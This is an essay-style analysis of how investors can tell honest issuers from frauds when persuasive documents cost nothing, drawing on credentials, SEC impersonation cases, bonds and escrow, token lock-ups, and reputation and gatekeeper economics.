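The European Union is trying to make signed credentials common. A 2024 regulation requires every member state to offer its residents a digital identity wallet by late December 2026. The wallet is an app that stores and presents credentials. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a similar wallet for businesses, which would suit an issuer like Alder better.

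### What each credential proves

| Credential | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Company registration or LEI | A legal entity with this name exists | Who really controls it |
| Verified identity of the founder | Whom to look for if the money disappears | Whether the founder intends to stay |
| Licence | A regulator lets this firm provide this service | Whether the message came from the firm, and whether the investment is any good |
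| Signed test report | The utility stated this result | Whether anyone will buy the sensor |
| Content provenance | Which key signed a file, and sometimes which tools edited it | Whether the contents are true |

Content provenance is the newest of these credentials. Cameras and editing software can attach a signed record to a photo or video, so a company could show that a video of its chief executive came from the company. But most genuine videos have no such record, and people can remove it, so a video without one could be real or fake.

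None of these credentials shows that a project is sound. Verified identity comes closest to deterring Birch, because it raises the chance of being held accountable for the lie. That works only if the verified person is the one in charge, and a fraudster can hire someone with a real passport to be the director.

### Real registers with unchecked entries

On October 29, 2026, the SEC sued BG Wealth Sharing and an affiliated trading platform, DSJ Exchange. *SEC alleges fake hedge fund forged seals to steal $130M* (Romero, 2026) describes the complaint, which no court has ruled on yet. BG Wealth called itself the world's largest hedge fund and promised at least 60% a month from AI trading signals that were supposedly right 99.6% of the time. At that rate, $1,000 becomes about $281,000 in a year, which was reason for suspicion even without checking a register. The SEC alleges that the platform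 displayed invented trades and profits, and that the two companies took more than $130 million between March and mid-June 2026 and returned no more than $25 million.

BG Wealth filed a Form ADV, which investment advisers use to describe themselves to the SEC, and claimed to be an "exempt reporting adviser". DSJ Exchange filed a Form D, a short notice that a company is selling securities under an exemption, for a supposed $100 million offering. According to the complaint, they then made certificates bearing the SEC's seal and sent investors to SEC websites to confirm the filings.

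The certificates were fake, but the filings were real, so someone who distrusted the certificate and checked the source would have found BG Wealth on a government website. In other cases, fake certificates even carried the genuine file numbers that firms had received on filing, according to an SEC alert. Checking BG Wealth's status as an exempt reporting adviser would have exposed it, because such advisers may advise only private funds, not individuals. They are not registered, and the SEC neither reviews their abilities nor issues certificates to any adviser. A Form D is no better as evidence, because nobody validates these forms, according to the Utah Division of Securities' *INVESTOR ALERT* (2026).

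An entry like this is close to an unsupported claim, even on a government website, because the filer may be untraceable. The SEC believes BG Wealth's founder used an assumed name, and it doesn't know the person's age or where they live. The SEC's *AI Investment Education Foundation Ltd* (2026) describes a purported adviser that filed a false Form ADV in June 2024. The SEC sued in November 2025 and won by default in April 2026, 22 months after the filing. It won a similar default judgment in June 2026.

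Filing in bulk is also easy. On August 27, 2026, the SEC charged 38 entities over false Forms ADV, according to its announcement, *False Forms ADV Filings* (2026). Many had given ownership details and figures identical or nearly identical to those of other supposed advisers. They listed Colorado addresses where they had no presence, and named one of two auditors that appear in no public registry of accounting firms. Two called themselves Abrdn Canada and LinkedIn Research Institute, names that resemble those of much better-known companies. In November 2025 the SEC had already charged six others, one of which gave the address of a jewellery store in a strip mall, according to Simpson Thacher's *SEC Charges Six Firms Impersonating as Investment Advisers* (2026).

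Much of this was easy to discover. BG Wealth's office was a virtual mailbox, its American phone number was dead, and its auditor was not in any registry either. Software could look up the auditor and compare a new form with thousands of old ones before the entry appears online. The argument against such checks is that exempt filings are supposed to be quick and cheap for honest firms. But a register that publishes anything it receives gives frauds a free credential. This is an example of the partial checking that causes problems in Vaccari's model.

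### Warnings that came first

Investors could have avoided BG Wealth by checking regulators' warnings, without understanding Form ADV. The Alberta Securities Commission said in May that it had put BG Wealth on a caution list in January 2026. Its notice *ASC warns public about suspected investment scheme called BG Wealth Sharing* (2026) followed on February 17. BG Wealth was not registered in Alberta. Utah published its own alert on March 10. The SEC's figure of $130 million covers money that arrived from March onwards, after both Alberta warnings.

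Money kept coming in after the FBI seized one of BG Wealth's web domains in April, which the supposed founder blamed on a "Chinese hacker". On May 26 the Washington State Department of Financial Institutions (2026) ordered both companies to stop. By then BG Wealth was demanding that anyone who wanted to withdraw pay 12% of their account's value.

Part of the reason may be how people heard about it. BG Wealth paid investors to recruit others through 12 levels, and one California promoter had about 5,000 people beneath them. Someone whose cousin has joined may feel no need to consult a regulator. The amounts were also small. The $130 million came from more than 223,000 blockchain addresses, or about $580 each, although one person can use several addresses. That is close to the amount below which an hour of checking no longer seems worthwhile.

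Warnings can also arrive too late. In November 2026 the SEC sued eight Colorado entities that it says took at least $37 million from more than 1,500 investors. Romero (2026), in *SEC sues eight fake advisor firms over $37m rotating crypto scheme*, describes fake advisory firms and platforms that replaced one another about every six months. EconoTimes' *SEC charges eight entities over alleged $37 million crypto fraud* (2026) reports four pairs of entities between August 2024 and May 2026. If a regulator takes six months to publish a warning, the scheme is already using another name.

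### Real credentials in the wrong hands

Sometimes an impostor presents a credential in which every fact is true. In September 2026 the SEC sued two entities behind Cryptoaiml, a supposed AI trading platform, over about $12.5 million from more than 300 investors. The average was roughly $40,000 per investor, enough to justify a phone call to check the credential.

*Fake signals, frozen accounts* (Romero, 2026) reports that the defendants posed as the president of Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, in a WhatsApp group called "Citadel AI Community". They copied his biography from the firm's website. In another group, they posed as an adviser at the brokerage Raymond James. Neither firm was involved. Anyone who looked up the president would have found that he existed and that the biography matched.

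Cryptoaiml's website also presented its regulatory filings as certification. Within 14 days of incorporating, the company had filed a Form D and registered with the US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN). The SEC alleges that the officer named on the Form D doesn't appear to exist and that someone forged the notarisation of his signature. TSAI Pro, another platform sued the same day, also told customers that the SEC oversaw it, according to Claims Journal's *Fake WhatsApp-Fueled Trades Bilked Investors, SEC Says* (2026).

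Stock promoters also borrow identities. Concorde International, a company with operations in Singapore, sold less than 3% of its equity on Nasdaq in April 2025 at $4 a share. The price reached $31.06 on July 9 and fell about 80% the next day. InvestmentNews' *Pump-and-dump lawsuit alleges scammers weaponized a real advisor's stolen identity* (2026) describes an investor's class action, whose claims remain unproven. The suit alleges that a fake Facebook advertisement led people to WhatsApp groups posing as Capital Trust Wealth Management, a real registered firm. Someone in the groups allegedly impersonated the firm's president and circulated copies of his professional qualification and SEC registration. The named plaintiff says he lost his life savings.

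In the SEC's *Beware of Fraudsters Impersonating Investment Professionals and Firms*, FBI and SEC staff report a significant increase in such impersonations and say that AI has helped make them more sophisticated. The SEC has also warned that some impostors make fake copies of public register reports in a real professional's name.

| What investors saw | What was wrong | Check that would have exposed it | Would a digital signature have helped? |
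|---|---|---|---|
| BG Wealth's certificates with the SEC's seal | Fake seal | Reading the SEC's own guidance, since it issues no such certificates | Only if investors expected the SEC to sign things |
| Filings by BG Wealth, DSJ Exchange and Cryptoaiml | Real register, unchecked entry | Reading the status, looking up the auditor, writing to the address | No, it would have confirmed only that somebody filed |
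| The "president" of Citadel Securities | True identity, wrong person | Calling the firm, comparing the payee's name | Yes, if investors had asked him to prove he held the key |
| The "president" of Capital Trust | True credentials, wrong person | Calling the firm | Yes, on the same condition |

Comparing the payee's name might have been the easiest of these checks for Cryptoaiml's victims. Those who paid by bank transfer sent money to companies such as Flavyo Trading Corporation, or to a sole proprietorship called Enjoy Time. The defendants explained these payees away as "market makers" and "cooperative suppliers".

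### Who checks, in Britain

The FCA (2026) announced in November that a third of British adults thought they had seen an investment promotion in the past year that used AI. Actuarial Post's *Check the firm before you invest as AI scams rise* gives the other figures, several of which are easy to misread.

Investment fraud reports that mention suspected AI rose from 193 in 2024/25 to 956 in 2025/26. These figures include only victims who noticed or guessed that AI was involved, so they miss anyone who chatted with a language model on WhatsApp believing it was a broker. Greater public awareness of AI could also explain part of the rise. There were 34,673 investment fraud reports in the calendar year 2025, according to Neighbourhood Alert, a British community messaging service, so roughly 3% mentioned AI. The true share is almost certainly higher. The average loss of £28,188 published with these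 figures is for all investment fraud, so it doesn't show that AI scams cost victims more.

Most frauds never appear in police figures. The FCA estimated from its research that around 800,000 people lost money to investment or pension scams in the year to May 2024. Neighbourhood Alert's figures work out to about 26,500 reports in 2024, or one for every 30 people in the FCA's estimate, though the periods and definitions differ.

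| FCA survey, November 2026 | Under-35s | Over-65s | All adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believe they have seen an AI-generated investment promotion | 56% | – | 33% |
| Say they could identify an AI investment scam | 74% | – | 62% |
| Would check that a firm has FCA authorisation before investing | 38% | 73% | – |

The confidence figures are people's opinions of their own ability, since nobody tested whether they could spot a scam. Only 49% of adults thought they could tell whether AI had made or altered a recording of a well-known person. The figure in the last row is probably too high, because people who say they would check don't always do it. According to Report Fraud's *UK victims lost £2.4 million a day to investment fraud in 2025*, people over 60 are the most likely to report investment fraud, partly because they have more savings to lose. Young people's lower rate therefore doesn't mean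 they lose the most.

The FCA estimates that people have used Firm Checker over 1.9 million times since January 2025, but we don't know how many of those searches stopped a payment. Critics quoted in Financial Reporter's *FCA launches new Firm Checker tool to tackle financial fraud* worry that a fraud using a real firm's name will pass the search and leave the victim more confident. They add that fraudsters use registered firms as decoys, then send victims to a different company to pay. The FCA advises people to contact the firm through the details on Firm Checker, which deals with a cloned name. With a decoy, the victim also has to check again when the payee changes, and by then may already trust the fraudster.

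### What verification costs

If 38% of a fraud's targets check the register and every check works, the fraud loses 38% of its victims, but it can replace them by contacting 61% more people. If 73% check, it has to contact 3.7 times as many. When writing to people is free, even that may be affordable, although finding an audience can still cost money. Registers therefore protect the people who use them much better than they deter fraud. Banks and messaging apps could help people who don't check by running the check automatically before a payment, at least when the payment goes through a bank, but BG Wealth's investors sent cryptocurrency.

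Credential checks can also exclude honest newcomers. In a hypothetical market of 200 established and 200 new issuers, half of each group is honest. Of the 100 honest issuers in each group, 70 established ones have a credential but only 20 new ones do. In both groups, 5 of the 100 frauds also get one. An established issuer without the credential has only a 24% chance of being honest, because 30 honest issuers and 95 frauds lack it. A new issuer without it has a 46% chance, slightly below the 50% it had before the check. Investors who apply the same standard to both groups would reject Alder because it is two years old. A one-person company may have no LEI, and the utilities that tested its sensor may have no software for signing credentials.

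Verifying credentials also creates privacy risks. Registers publish the names, numbers and career histories that impostors need. Founders who prove their identity have to give documents to another company, and thieves may steal them. Signed credentials can reduce this exposure by letting the holder reveal one fact without the rest. The W3C's standard revocation list has room for at least 131,072 credentials, so an issuer who sees somebody download it can't easily tell whose credential that person is checking. A verifier could also confirm that it knows who the founder is and give the name only to a court. Buyers would then know that someone could find Alder's founder, without learning the founder's home address.

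Birch's owner could accept all of this. Someone willing to use a real name can register a real company, pass the identity check, and plan to leave the country before anyone asks for their money back.

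## Bonds, in which issuers put their own money at risk

Buyers have some protection against an owner who plans to leave the country if something valuable has to stay behind. A bond, in this sense, is value that an issuer puts at risk and loses if it breaks its promise. (Investors also use the word for a tradable loan, which is a different thing.)

A bond works just as well when persuasive documents cost nothing to produce, because an issuer's loss depends on what happens later, not on what it writes. Suppose Alder and Birch each hand $2 million to a neutral party, who will return it once the sensor works. Alder expects to get its money back and Birch doesn't, however good Birch's prospectus is. Bonds also make it expensive to run many frauds at once. Fifty prospectuses now cost about as much as one, but fifty bonds of $2 million tie up $100 million.

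### Owners who keep their shares

The simplest thing an owner can put at risk is a stake in the company. Leland and Pyle (1977) argued in *Informational Asymmetries, Financial Structure, and Financial Intermediation* that when entrepreneurs know what their projects are worth and investors don't, investors can judge a project by how much of the company the owner keeps.

Owners who dislike risk would rather not keep a large stake, because it leaves too much of their wealth in one company. Owners of better projects are willing to bear more of that risk, so investors pay more for companies whose owners keep more. As in Spence's model, the owners' choices then confirm the investors' belief that a larger stake indicates a better project.

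In Leland and Pyle's worked example, the amount by which a project's value exceeds its cost is proportional to −ln(1 − α) − α, where α is the fraction the owner keeps. The multiplier is larger if the owner dislikes risk more, or if the project carries more risk of its own that is unrelated to the wider market. With a multiplier of $10 million, investors would infer the following:

| Share the owner keeps | Inferred value above cost |
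|---|---|
| 0% | $0 |
| 20% | $0.2 million |
| 50% | $1.9 million |
| 80% | $8.1 million |

This signal burdens owners of good projects, who hold more of their own company than they would if they could prove its value.

The model assumes that the money raised goes into the project, so it describes honest owners of better and worse projects. Birch's owner intends to take the money. Birch can create a billion shares for almost nothing, sell 200 million of them at five cents to raise $10 million, and keep 800 million with a paper value of $40 million. The owner loses nothing by disappearing, because those 800 million shares were never worth anything. Even $1 million of the owner's cash in the company's bank account would not be a bond, because the owner could withdraw it along with the investors' money. To deter Birch's owner, the stake has to be worth something without the project, and someone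 other than the owner has to hold it.

### How large a bond has to be

Suppose Birch's sale brings in $10 million and costs $2 million to run, so its take, G, is $8 million. A fraud has a 50% chance, p, of getting caught. If caught, it loses only its bond, B, because the money is already abroad. With a free document, the mimicry condition requires p times B to be at least G, so the bond must be at least G/p, or $16 million, which is more than the whole sale raises. If the authorities could also recover the $8 million from a caught fraud, a bond of $8 million would be enough.

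Paying out the money in stages helps far more. Suppose a neutral party holds the $8 million and releases $1 million at a time, with a check after each payment. Birch can take only $1 million before the first check, so a $2 million bond deters it. The bond is still enough if Birch has an even chance of passing each check, because its expected take over all eight payments is just under $2 million (1 + 0.5 + 0.25 and so on) and it will almost certainly lose the bond.

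This calculation assumes that each check is an independent chance to catch Birch. Suppose instead that Birch has an even chance of having a forgery good enough to fool the checker every time. Half the time it takes all $8 million and recovers its bond, and otherwise it takes $1 million and loses the bond. Its expected take is then $4.5 million, and because it loses the bond only half the time, the bond has to be $9 million to offset that. Generative AI makes this a concern, since a checker who accepts one invented test report by email will probably accept the next seven. An engineer who visits a different water main each time would be much harder to fool repeatedly.

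Posting a bond also costs honest issuers money. Suppose Alder needs two years to finish its project, its capital costs 15% a year, the bond earns 4% a year, and the checker wrongly fails 2% of honest projects.

| | One payment of $8 million | Eight payments of $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Bond that deters Birch | $16 million | $2 million |
| Alder's cost of tying up that money | $3.5 million | $0.4 million |
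| Chance that Alder wrongly loses the bond | 2% | 15% |
| Expected cost of losing it wrongly | $0.3 million | $0.3 million |
| Alder's total expected cost | $3.8 million | $0.7 million |

If funding is worth $3 million to Alder, it would refuse the large bond and accept the small one. Adding more stages would not necessarily be better, because each check costs money and creates another chance of a mistake. Some spending also can't be split up. For example, Alder can't build a $4 million production line with a $1 million payment.

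If the buyers or the checker receive a forfeited bond, they gain by declaring that a working sensor has failed. Destroying the money or giving it to charity removes that temptation, but then the bond doesn't compensate cheated buyers.

Alder has only $100,000 in assets, so it could not put up $2 million itself. It could instead pay a surety, a company (often an insurer) that promises to pay if Alder doesn't deliver and then claims the money back from Alder. Builders on large American federal projects have to provide such bonds. A surety that expected to lose $2 million half of the time would have to charge Birch at least $1 million, so sureties have a strong reason to investigate before they set a price. Buyers may learn more from a surety's willingness to insure Alder for a low fee than from the bond itself, as long as the surety has the money to pay.

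### Who decides that a promise was broken

A bond works only if someone can judge after the sale whether the issuer was honest. That is easier than judging beforehand.

| Form | What the issuer can lose | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Retention: keeping part of the issue | The value of what it kept | Nobody, since the price simply falls |
| Lock-up: no sales before a set date | The chance to sell early at a high price | The underwriter or whoever controls the lock |
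| Vesting: receiving a stake in stages | The part not yet received | The company's board or whoever controls the release |
| Escrow with milestones | Money from the sale that the escrow agent still holds | The escrow agent, an expert or a vote of the buyers |
| Surety | The surety's money at first, then the issuer's | The surety, or a court if there is a dispute |
| Deposit in a program | The deposit | The program, using facts it can read |

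Lock-ups would not stop Birch from taking the proceeds of the sale, but they help when insiders plan to promote a worthless stock or token and then sell their own holdings, because the wait gives other people time to discover the truth. If a lie has a 10% chance of exposure every month, about 28% of such schemes survive a one-year lock-up and about 2% survive a three-year one. In an IPO, insiders typically agree with the underwriters not to sell for about six months, but the underwriters can release them early.

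A founder who leaves before a stake fully vests forfeits the rest of it. In a company with one employee, that employee may well decide whether the founder has left. Alder would need an outside trustee for its vesting promise to mean much.

Escrow depends on precise milestones. Birch could try to meet "Complete development of the sensor" with a polished report, but no report can meet "Find eight of ten leaks on a main that the escrow agent's engineer chooses." The final payments should still be small, or go directly to suppliers, so that a patient fraudster gains little by passing every test.

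A program can hold a deposit and take it away automatically, but only for violations it can detect itself. On the Ethereum blockchain, validators, the participants who confirm transactions, each deposit at least 32 Ether. If a validator signs two conflicting versions of the ledger, anyone can submit both signatures as proof, and the software destroys part of the deposit. But a program on a blockchain can't check for itself whether a sensor in a water main found a leak. Someone has to report the result, and that person effectively decides whether the deposit is lost.

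### What founders' stakes predicted in token sales

Initial coin offerings provide the most data on retention, because issuers chose freely how many tokens to keep and the tokens often traded soon afterwards. *ICO Success and Post-ICO Performance* (Lyandres, Palazzo and Rabetti, 2020), a working paper later published in *Management Science*, combined 19 data sources on about 7,500 attempted offerings. The average issuer sold 56% of its tokens, and about one in ten sold all of them. Each additional percentage point of tokens offered for sale was associated with 1.5% less money raised.

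Lyandres and colleagues also followed what the teams did afterwards, which is closer to what an investor cares about. Projects that offered a share of their tokens 24 percentage points (one standard deviation) larger, and so kept less, increased their total number of code revisions by 7.8 percentage points less over the following year, and the number of wallets holding their tokens grew by 9.1 points less. These effects are real but small, at 9% and 7% of a standard deviation. Software can now cheaply fake both code revisions and token-holding wallets.

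Davydiuk, Gupta and Rosen (2023), in *De-Crypto-ing Signals in Initial Coin Offerings*, likewise found that issuers who kept more tokens raised money more successfully and were more likely to develop a working product. Temple University's *Testing Finance Theories in the ICO Market*, a summary of the research, explains this in Leland and Pyle's terms, noting that an issuer who keeps more tokens has fewer to sell.

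Davydiuk and colleagues also found that retention was a stronger signal when the market was crowded and investors had less time to investigate each project. If free documents lead to more offerings, investors will probably rely more on founders' stakes. That would help Alder, but it would also give Birch a reason to keep more of its worthless shares and advertise that it has done so.

In data on 759 token sales from before 2021, issuers that kept twice the share of tokens raised roughly a quarter more money, mostly because of tokens set aside for founders, employees and advisers. About half of the white papers also mentioned a lock-up or vesting, which commit holders not to sell for a time, but this had no detectable effect on the amount raised. Bourveau and colleagues had also found no clear link between these commitments and the amount raised.

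Tokens with such a restriction had returns over the first 12 months after the sale, measured against the average token, about 38 percentage points lower than those of tokens without one. Lock-ups that ended on a single date accounted for the gap, while gradual vesting made no detectable difference. This may be because many of these lock-ups ended within the 12 months and let insiders sell everything at once. Teams with weaker projects may also have felt more need to promise a lock-up.

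Like most of the white paper studies, this research measured success more than honesty.

An investor also has to know what the founders actually kept. Before its token sale, Aditus said in its white paper that it was offering 45% of its tokens. A version from after the sale said 25%, and a later one omitted the figure. Lyandres and colleagues also recorded whether projects used an escrow account, and found that this tended not to be related to how well the projects did. That may be because their data don't separate independent escrow agents from friends of the founder.

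### Locks that existed only on paper

Token issuers had an unusual chance to make their promises binding. The program that issues a token can also lock the founders' share until a set date, without a trustee. Many white papers mentioned such time locks.

Cohney, Hoffman and colleagues (2019), in *Coin-Operated Capitalism*, checked whether the code behind token sales did what the documents promised. They examined 50 of the biggest sales of 2017, which had raised about $2.6 billion in total, and could read the token code for 45 of them.

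| What issuers promised or could do | Projects | What the code showed |
|---|---|---|
| Promised to limit the number of tokens | 40 | 11 had no limit in the code |
| Promised vesting for insiders | 36 | 25 had no vesting in the code |
| Could change the token's program after the sale | 12 | 8 had not told buyers |

The audit may have missed some locks, because Cohney and colleagues checked the projects as a skilled investor with limited time would, and a project can put its lock in a separate program. They did count the separate programs they knew about, and even a generous allowance for errors would leave many broken promises. Each project had raised more than $20 million and could easily have paid a programmer to write a lock.

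A lock on tokens can cover less than it seems to, as it did at the messaging company Kik. Kik created ten trillion tokens called Kin, kept 30% and gave 60% to a foundation that was supposed to take over the project. Its white paper promised to release Kik's share at 10% a quarter, and the code did so. For the foundation's share, Kik published a schedule so detailed that it gave the balance for a particular day in 2019, but the auditors couldn't find that schedule in the code. Whoever held the secret keys to a separate program controlled those tokens, and nothing in the code prevented Kik from holding the keys.

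A team may be able to get around even a lock written into the code. If it can create new tokens, it could make more outside the lock and announce that its product will accept them. If it can replace the program, it could remove the lock. The digital bank project Polybius told buyers that it would modify its program to let token holders vote, and that changes would then need two thirds of the votes. But the code let Polybius propose an entirely new program, which took effect after three days for every holder who didn't opt out.

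Tokens whose issuers had promised vesting tended to earn better returns than other tokens, but among those with the promise, writing the vesting into code made no detectable difference to returns. The first finding conflicts with the results from the 759 token sales, perhaps because the 50 projects here were all very large. Of the five most popular English-language rating sites, only one published anything about the quality of a project's code, and it published little.

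In 2017, therefore, anybody could copy the promise, and few buyers had the skill to check it against the code, which was public. Today a buyer can ask a language model to look for the lock and for any way to create extra tokens or replace the program. This should catch most of the missing locks in the table, as long as the issuer has published readable code, but the buyer still won't learn who holds the keys.

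### What happens when a lock-up ends

A real stake can also give a founder a reason to keep a project running after the sale. Dong, Wang and Wu (2026), in *Who Keeps a Bubble Alive?*, model a token that pays nothing and is worth only what the next buyer will give for it. Someone has to maintain the market where holders resell it, and that person pays the whole cost but gains only in proportion to their own holding. Suppose another year of upkeep costs the team $1 million and preserves $20 million of value. A team holding 10% gains $2 million and does the work, but a team holding 4% would gain only $0.8 million, less than the upkeep costs, so it lets the market close.

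In the model, the token can have a positive price only if the team holds at least some minimum share. If investors learn that the team's share will drop below the minimum next December, the price collapses immediately. Nobody will buy in December, so nobody buys in November to resell, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier month. The result holds only if the team can't sell, hedge or pledge its stake. A founder with ten million locked tokens could sell futures on ten million tokens and lose nothing if the price fell, even though the tokens stayed locked.

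Prices have sometimes moved as the model predicts. In January 2023 the foundation behind the trading platform dYdX postponed the first release of insiders' tokens from February to December, and the token's price rose on the news. It fell in late November ahead of the release, as did the prices of two other tokens with large upcoming releases. Fear of extra selling would also explain these moves. In the stock market, where a share is also a claim on profits, Dong and colleagues cite a study of 1,948 IPO lock-ups in which prices fell by about 1.5% relative to the market in the three days around expiry.

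The end of a lock-up doesn't always push the price down. In April 2025 insiders became free to sell 40 million $TRUMP tokens, which Donald Trump had launched shortly before his second inauguration, and the price rose by about 10% over the following days. McGrath (2025), in *Trump’s memecoin enjoys surprise 10% surge after sales lock up is lifted*, also reports that the token had lost 90% of its value since January 19. The lock-up was in force for nearly all of that time, so it did little for people who had bought in January.

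Many recent token projects have sold only a small part of their supply while the rest vests over several years. According to CryptoSlate's *Crypto insiders stopped buying new tokens 2 years ago*, small investors usually buy from the 10% to 15% of tokens available for trading. If a project creates a billion tokens and 100 million of them trade at $1, its headline value is $1 billion, even though buyers have paid for only a tenth of the tokens. The data company Memento Research found that all 28 tokens that launched in 2025 with a headline value of $1 billion or more had fallen, by a median of about 81%.

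The Memento figures show that a large locked stake did not guarantee quality, although by Leland and Pyle's reasoning a project that holds back 85% or more of its tokens should be excellent. Insiders may have paid very little for those tokens, and a small float makes it easier to push up the price, as in a pump-and-dump. The figures don't show that lock-ups caused the losses, because The Defiant's *Token Launches With Low FDVs Vastly Outperformed Hyped Debuts in 2025* reports that most of the year's new tokens lost value, including many smaller ones.

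Insiders' lock-ups also cover only part of the new supply. Tokenomist, which sells data on token releases, counted $97.4 billion of tokens released in 2025 and attributed more than 80% to non-insider allocations, such as treasuries, community rewards and exchange listings. That label can mislead, since a project's team may well control its treasury, as Kik's case suggests. The Defiant's *Only 1 in 10 Weak Token Launches Recovered in 2025*, citing a report by Arrakis, a firm that manages trading for token projects, lists token giveaways, allocations to exchanges and loans to professional traders as sources of early selling. A team that can't sell its own tokens may still be able to lend some of the project's tokens to a trader who can sell them.

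Some in the industry now want tokens released as a project performs instead of on fixed dates. Daftary and Balakrishnan (2026) propose this in *State of Token Markets*, where they call 2024 and 2025 an "incredibly dilutive period." The proposal would require a measure of performance that the team can't fake. If the measure were revenue, a team could use hidden wallets to buy its own service, which would cost it little because it would get the money back.

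Another approach restricts the founders' access to the money as well as the tokens. On MetaDAO, a platform for token sales, buyers get control over the project's treasury, so the founders can't take everything on the first day. Delphi Digital's *MetaDAO Musings* credits this for part of the platform's popularity but warns that such sales still tend to attract the wrong issuers, because startups don't want to answer to a large crowd from the beginning. A strong team can often raise money from venture capitalists instead. Birch would also avoid the platform, unless its owner could secretly buy enough tokens to control the treasury.

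## Reputation and the intermediaries who lend it

A seller with a good reputation can have a lot to lose by cheating, even if it has posted no bond. Customers pay it more, and they will stop if they learn that it cheated them. Economists therefore treat a reputation as the value of the future income that cheating would destroy.

### When honesty pays

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked when the threat of losing customers is enough by itself to keep firms honest. They assumed that no court enforces promises, that owners care only about money, and that customers tell each other everything, so a firm that cheats one customer loses them all. Even then, firms cheat if competition has pushed the price down to the cost of a good product, because an honest firm has no extra profit to lose. To prevent cheating, customers have to pay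 a premium, which Klein and Leffler liken to "protection money", and the future premiums have to be worth more than the one-off gain from cheating.

A premium of m a year, received forever, is worth m/r today if the interest rate is r. The seller stays honest if m/r is greater than G, its one-off gain from cheating. With a premium of $2 million a year and interest at 10%, the reputation is worth $20 million, so the seller would turn down a gain of $15 million from cheating but not one of $25 million.

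Those premiums attract competitors, who can't win customers with a lower price because customers would realise that a cheaper firm had too little to lose. Instead, they spend money on things that would be worthless if the firm closed in disgrace, such as an expensive sign or a carpet cut to fit one shop. In the end the premium is only a normal return on that spending.

Shapiro (1983), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, explains the premium as compensation for building a reputation. In an earlier version, *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation* (1980), the price of a good product equals its cost plus the interest rate times the difference between that cost and the cost of the worst product a seller may legally offer.

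Suppose the good product costs $100 to make, the worst one costs $40, and interest is 10% a year. The good product then sells for $106. A newcomer whom nobody trusts yet can charge only $40 in the first year, so it loses $60. After that it earns $6 a year, which is worth $60 at 10% interest. An established seller that switched to the worst product would save $60 once and lose the same $6 a year.

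### What makes a good name worth less than the take

The table takes the same premium of $2 million a year and changes one condition at a time.

| Condition | What a cheat expects to lose |
|---|---|
| The seller stays in business forever and customers always find out | $20 million |
| The seller plans to close in three years | $5 million |
| Customers have a one-in-four chance of finding out | $5 million |
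| The premium is only $0.2 million a year | $2 million |
| The owner can rebuild the same trust under a new name for $0.5 million | $0.5 million |

Klein and Leffler assumed that a firm caught cheating can't return to the industry under another name. That assumption was reasonable for makers of washing machines, but the fake advisers that the SEC sued in Colorado changed names about every six months.

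A short horizon can weaken trust more than the table suggests. If customers know which sale will be a firm's last, they expect it to cheat on that sale, then on the one before, and so on back to the first. The token's price collapsed in the same way in Dong and colleagues' model. Klein and Leffler note that premiums can still work if customers know that the firm will close someday but not when. A company that plans to sell shares only once is in the worst position, because it has no later sales to lose by cheating.

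The premium needed to keep sellers honest also rises when customers take longer to discover quality. In Shapiro's formula, if customers need five years to learn what they bought, the price of the $100 product rises from $106 to about $137. If they have only a one-in-ten chance of finding out each year, it rises to $160. Buyers of a startup's shares may easily wait five years to learn whether the technology works.

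Klein and Leffler's result also depends on how much a cheat can sell. At an interest rate of 5%, some price is high enough to keep a firm honest as long as cheating wouldn't let it expand its output by more than 20 times. Factories can rarely expand that much because their costs climb as they grow, but Birch can print a billion shares for nothing. Its sales are limited only by the number of people it can persuade, and software that writes to everyone at once raises that number.

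### Borrowing a name

Alder has no reputation and plans only one sale, so it has to borrow someone else's reputation. Gatekeepers are intermediaries whose approval investors rely on, such as underwriters, auditors, venture capital firms and exchanges. Unlike Alder, they deal with many companies over many years, so they have future business to lose.

*Venture Capitalist Certification in Initial Public Offerings* (Megginson and Weiss, 1991) gives three conditions for a gatekeeper's approval to be believable. The gatekeeper must have a reputation that it would lose by approving an overpriced issue. That reputation must be worth more than the largest payment anyone could offer for a false approval. The approval must also be expensive for the issuer, and its price must rise with how much investors don't know about the company.

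Megginson and Weiss tested whether venture capital backing reassures buyers of new shares. They paired 320 American IPOs from 1983 to 1987 that had such backing with unbacked IPOs of similar size in the same industry. New shares typically rise in price on the first day of trading because issuers sell them at a discount to attract uncertain buyers. The average rise was 7.1% for the backed companies and 11.9% for the others, which suggests that buyers of the backed companies needed less of a discount. On a $10 million offering, the difference is worth about $480,000 to the issuer. The backed companies also went public younger, and 267 of them had one of the eight biggest accounting firms as auditor, compared with 219 of the others.

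A rival study of the same years found no difference in first-day price jumps. When Megginson and Weiss compared their venture-backed companies with all 991 other offerings of similar minimum size, the gap shrank to half a percentage point (7.1% against 7.6%). They prefer the matched comparison because about half of the 991 were in industries with no venture capital. That seems right to me, but a result that depends this much on the comparison group deserves some caution.

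Other evidence supports this. Booth and Smith (1986), in *Capital Raising, Underwriting and the Certification Hypothesis*, studied 964 share issues by companies that were already public. Among industrial companies, underwriters earned more when a larger part of the risk was specific to the company, the part outsiders find hardest to judge. Carter and Manaster (1990), in *Initial Public Offerings and Underwriter Reputation*, found that prestigious underwriters handled less risky offerings. New shares tend to lag the market over three years, and Carter, Dark and Singh (1998), in *Underwriter reputation, initial returns, and the long-run performance of IPO stocks*, found that they lagged less when the underwriter was prestigious.

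Good underwriters may simply choose good companies, and Megginson and Weiss couldn't tell whether the companies without venture capital had asked for it and been refused. Investors don't need to care which explanation is right, as long as frauds can't get the same approval. But these studies measured prices and risk, not fraud, so they are only indirect evidence that an underwriter's name would distinguish Alder from Birch.

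### Why gatekeepers fail

Gatekeepers check companies for investors, but those companies hire and pay them. In 1990, federal judge Frank Easterbrook wrote that it would be irrational for an accounting firm to join a client's fraud, because its reputation was worth much more than one fee. Coffee (2019), in *Why Do Auditors Fail?*, replies that such irrational behavior seems increasingly common.

Auditors sometimes go along with managers partly because one client can become too valuable. Coffee, a law professor at Columbia, said in Multinational Monitor's *Accounting For Bad Accounting* that a client used to provide less than 1% of an auditor's revenue. Once auditors also sold consulting to the companies they audited, each client was worth far more. Penalties fell at the same time, since the Supreme Court ruled in 1994 that investors can't sue people who merely aided a securities fraud. In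 *Understanding Enron*, Coffee argues that in the 1990s the expected cost of going along with managers fell while the benefits rose, and companies had to correct their accounts more often.

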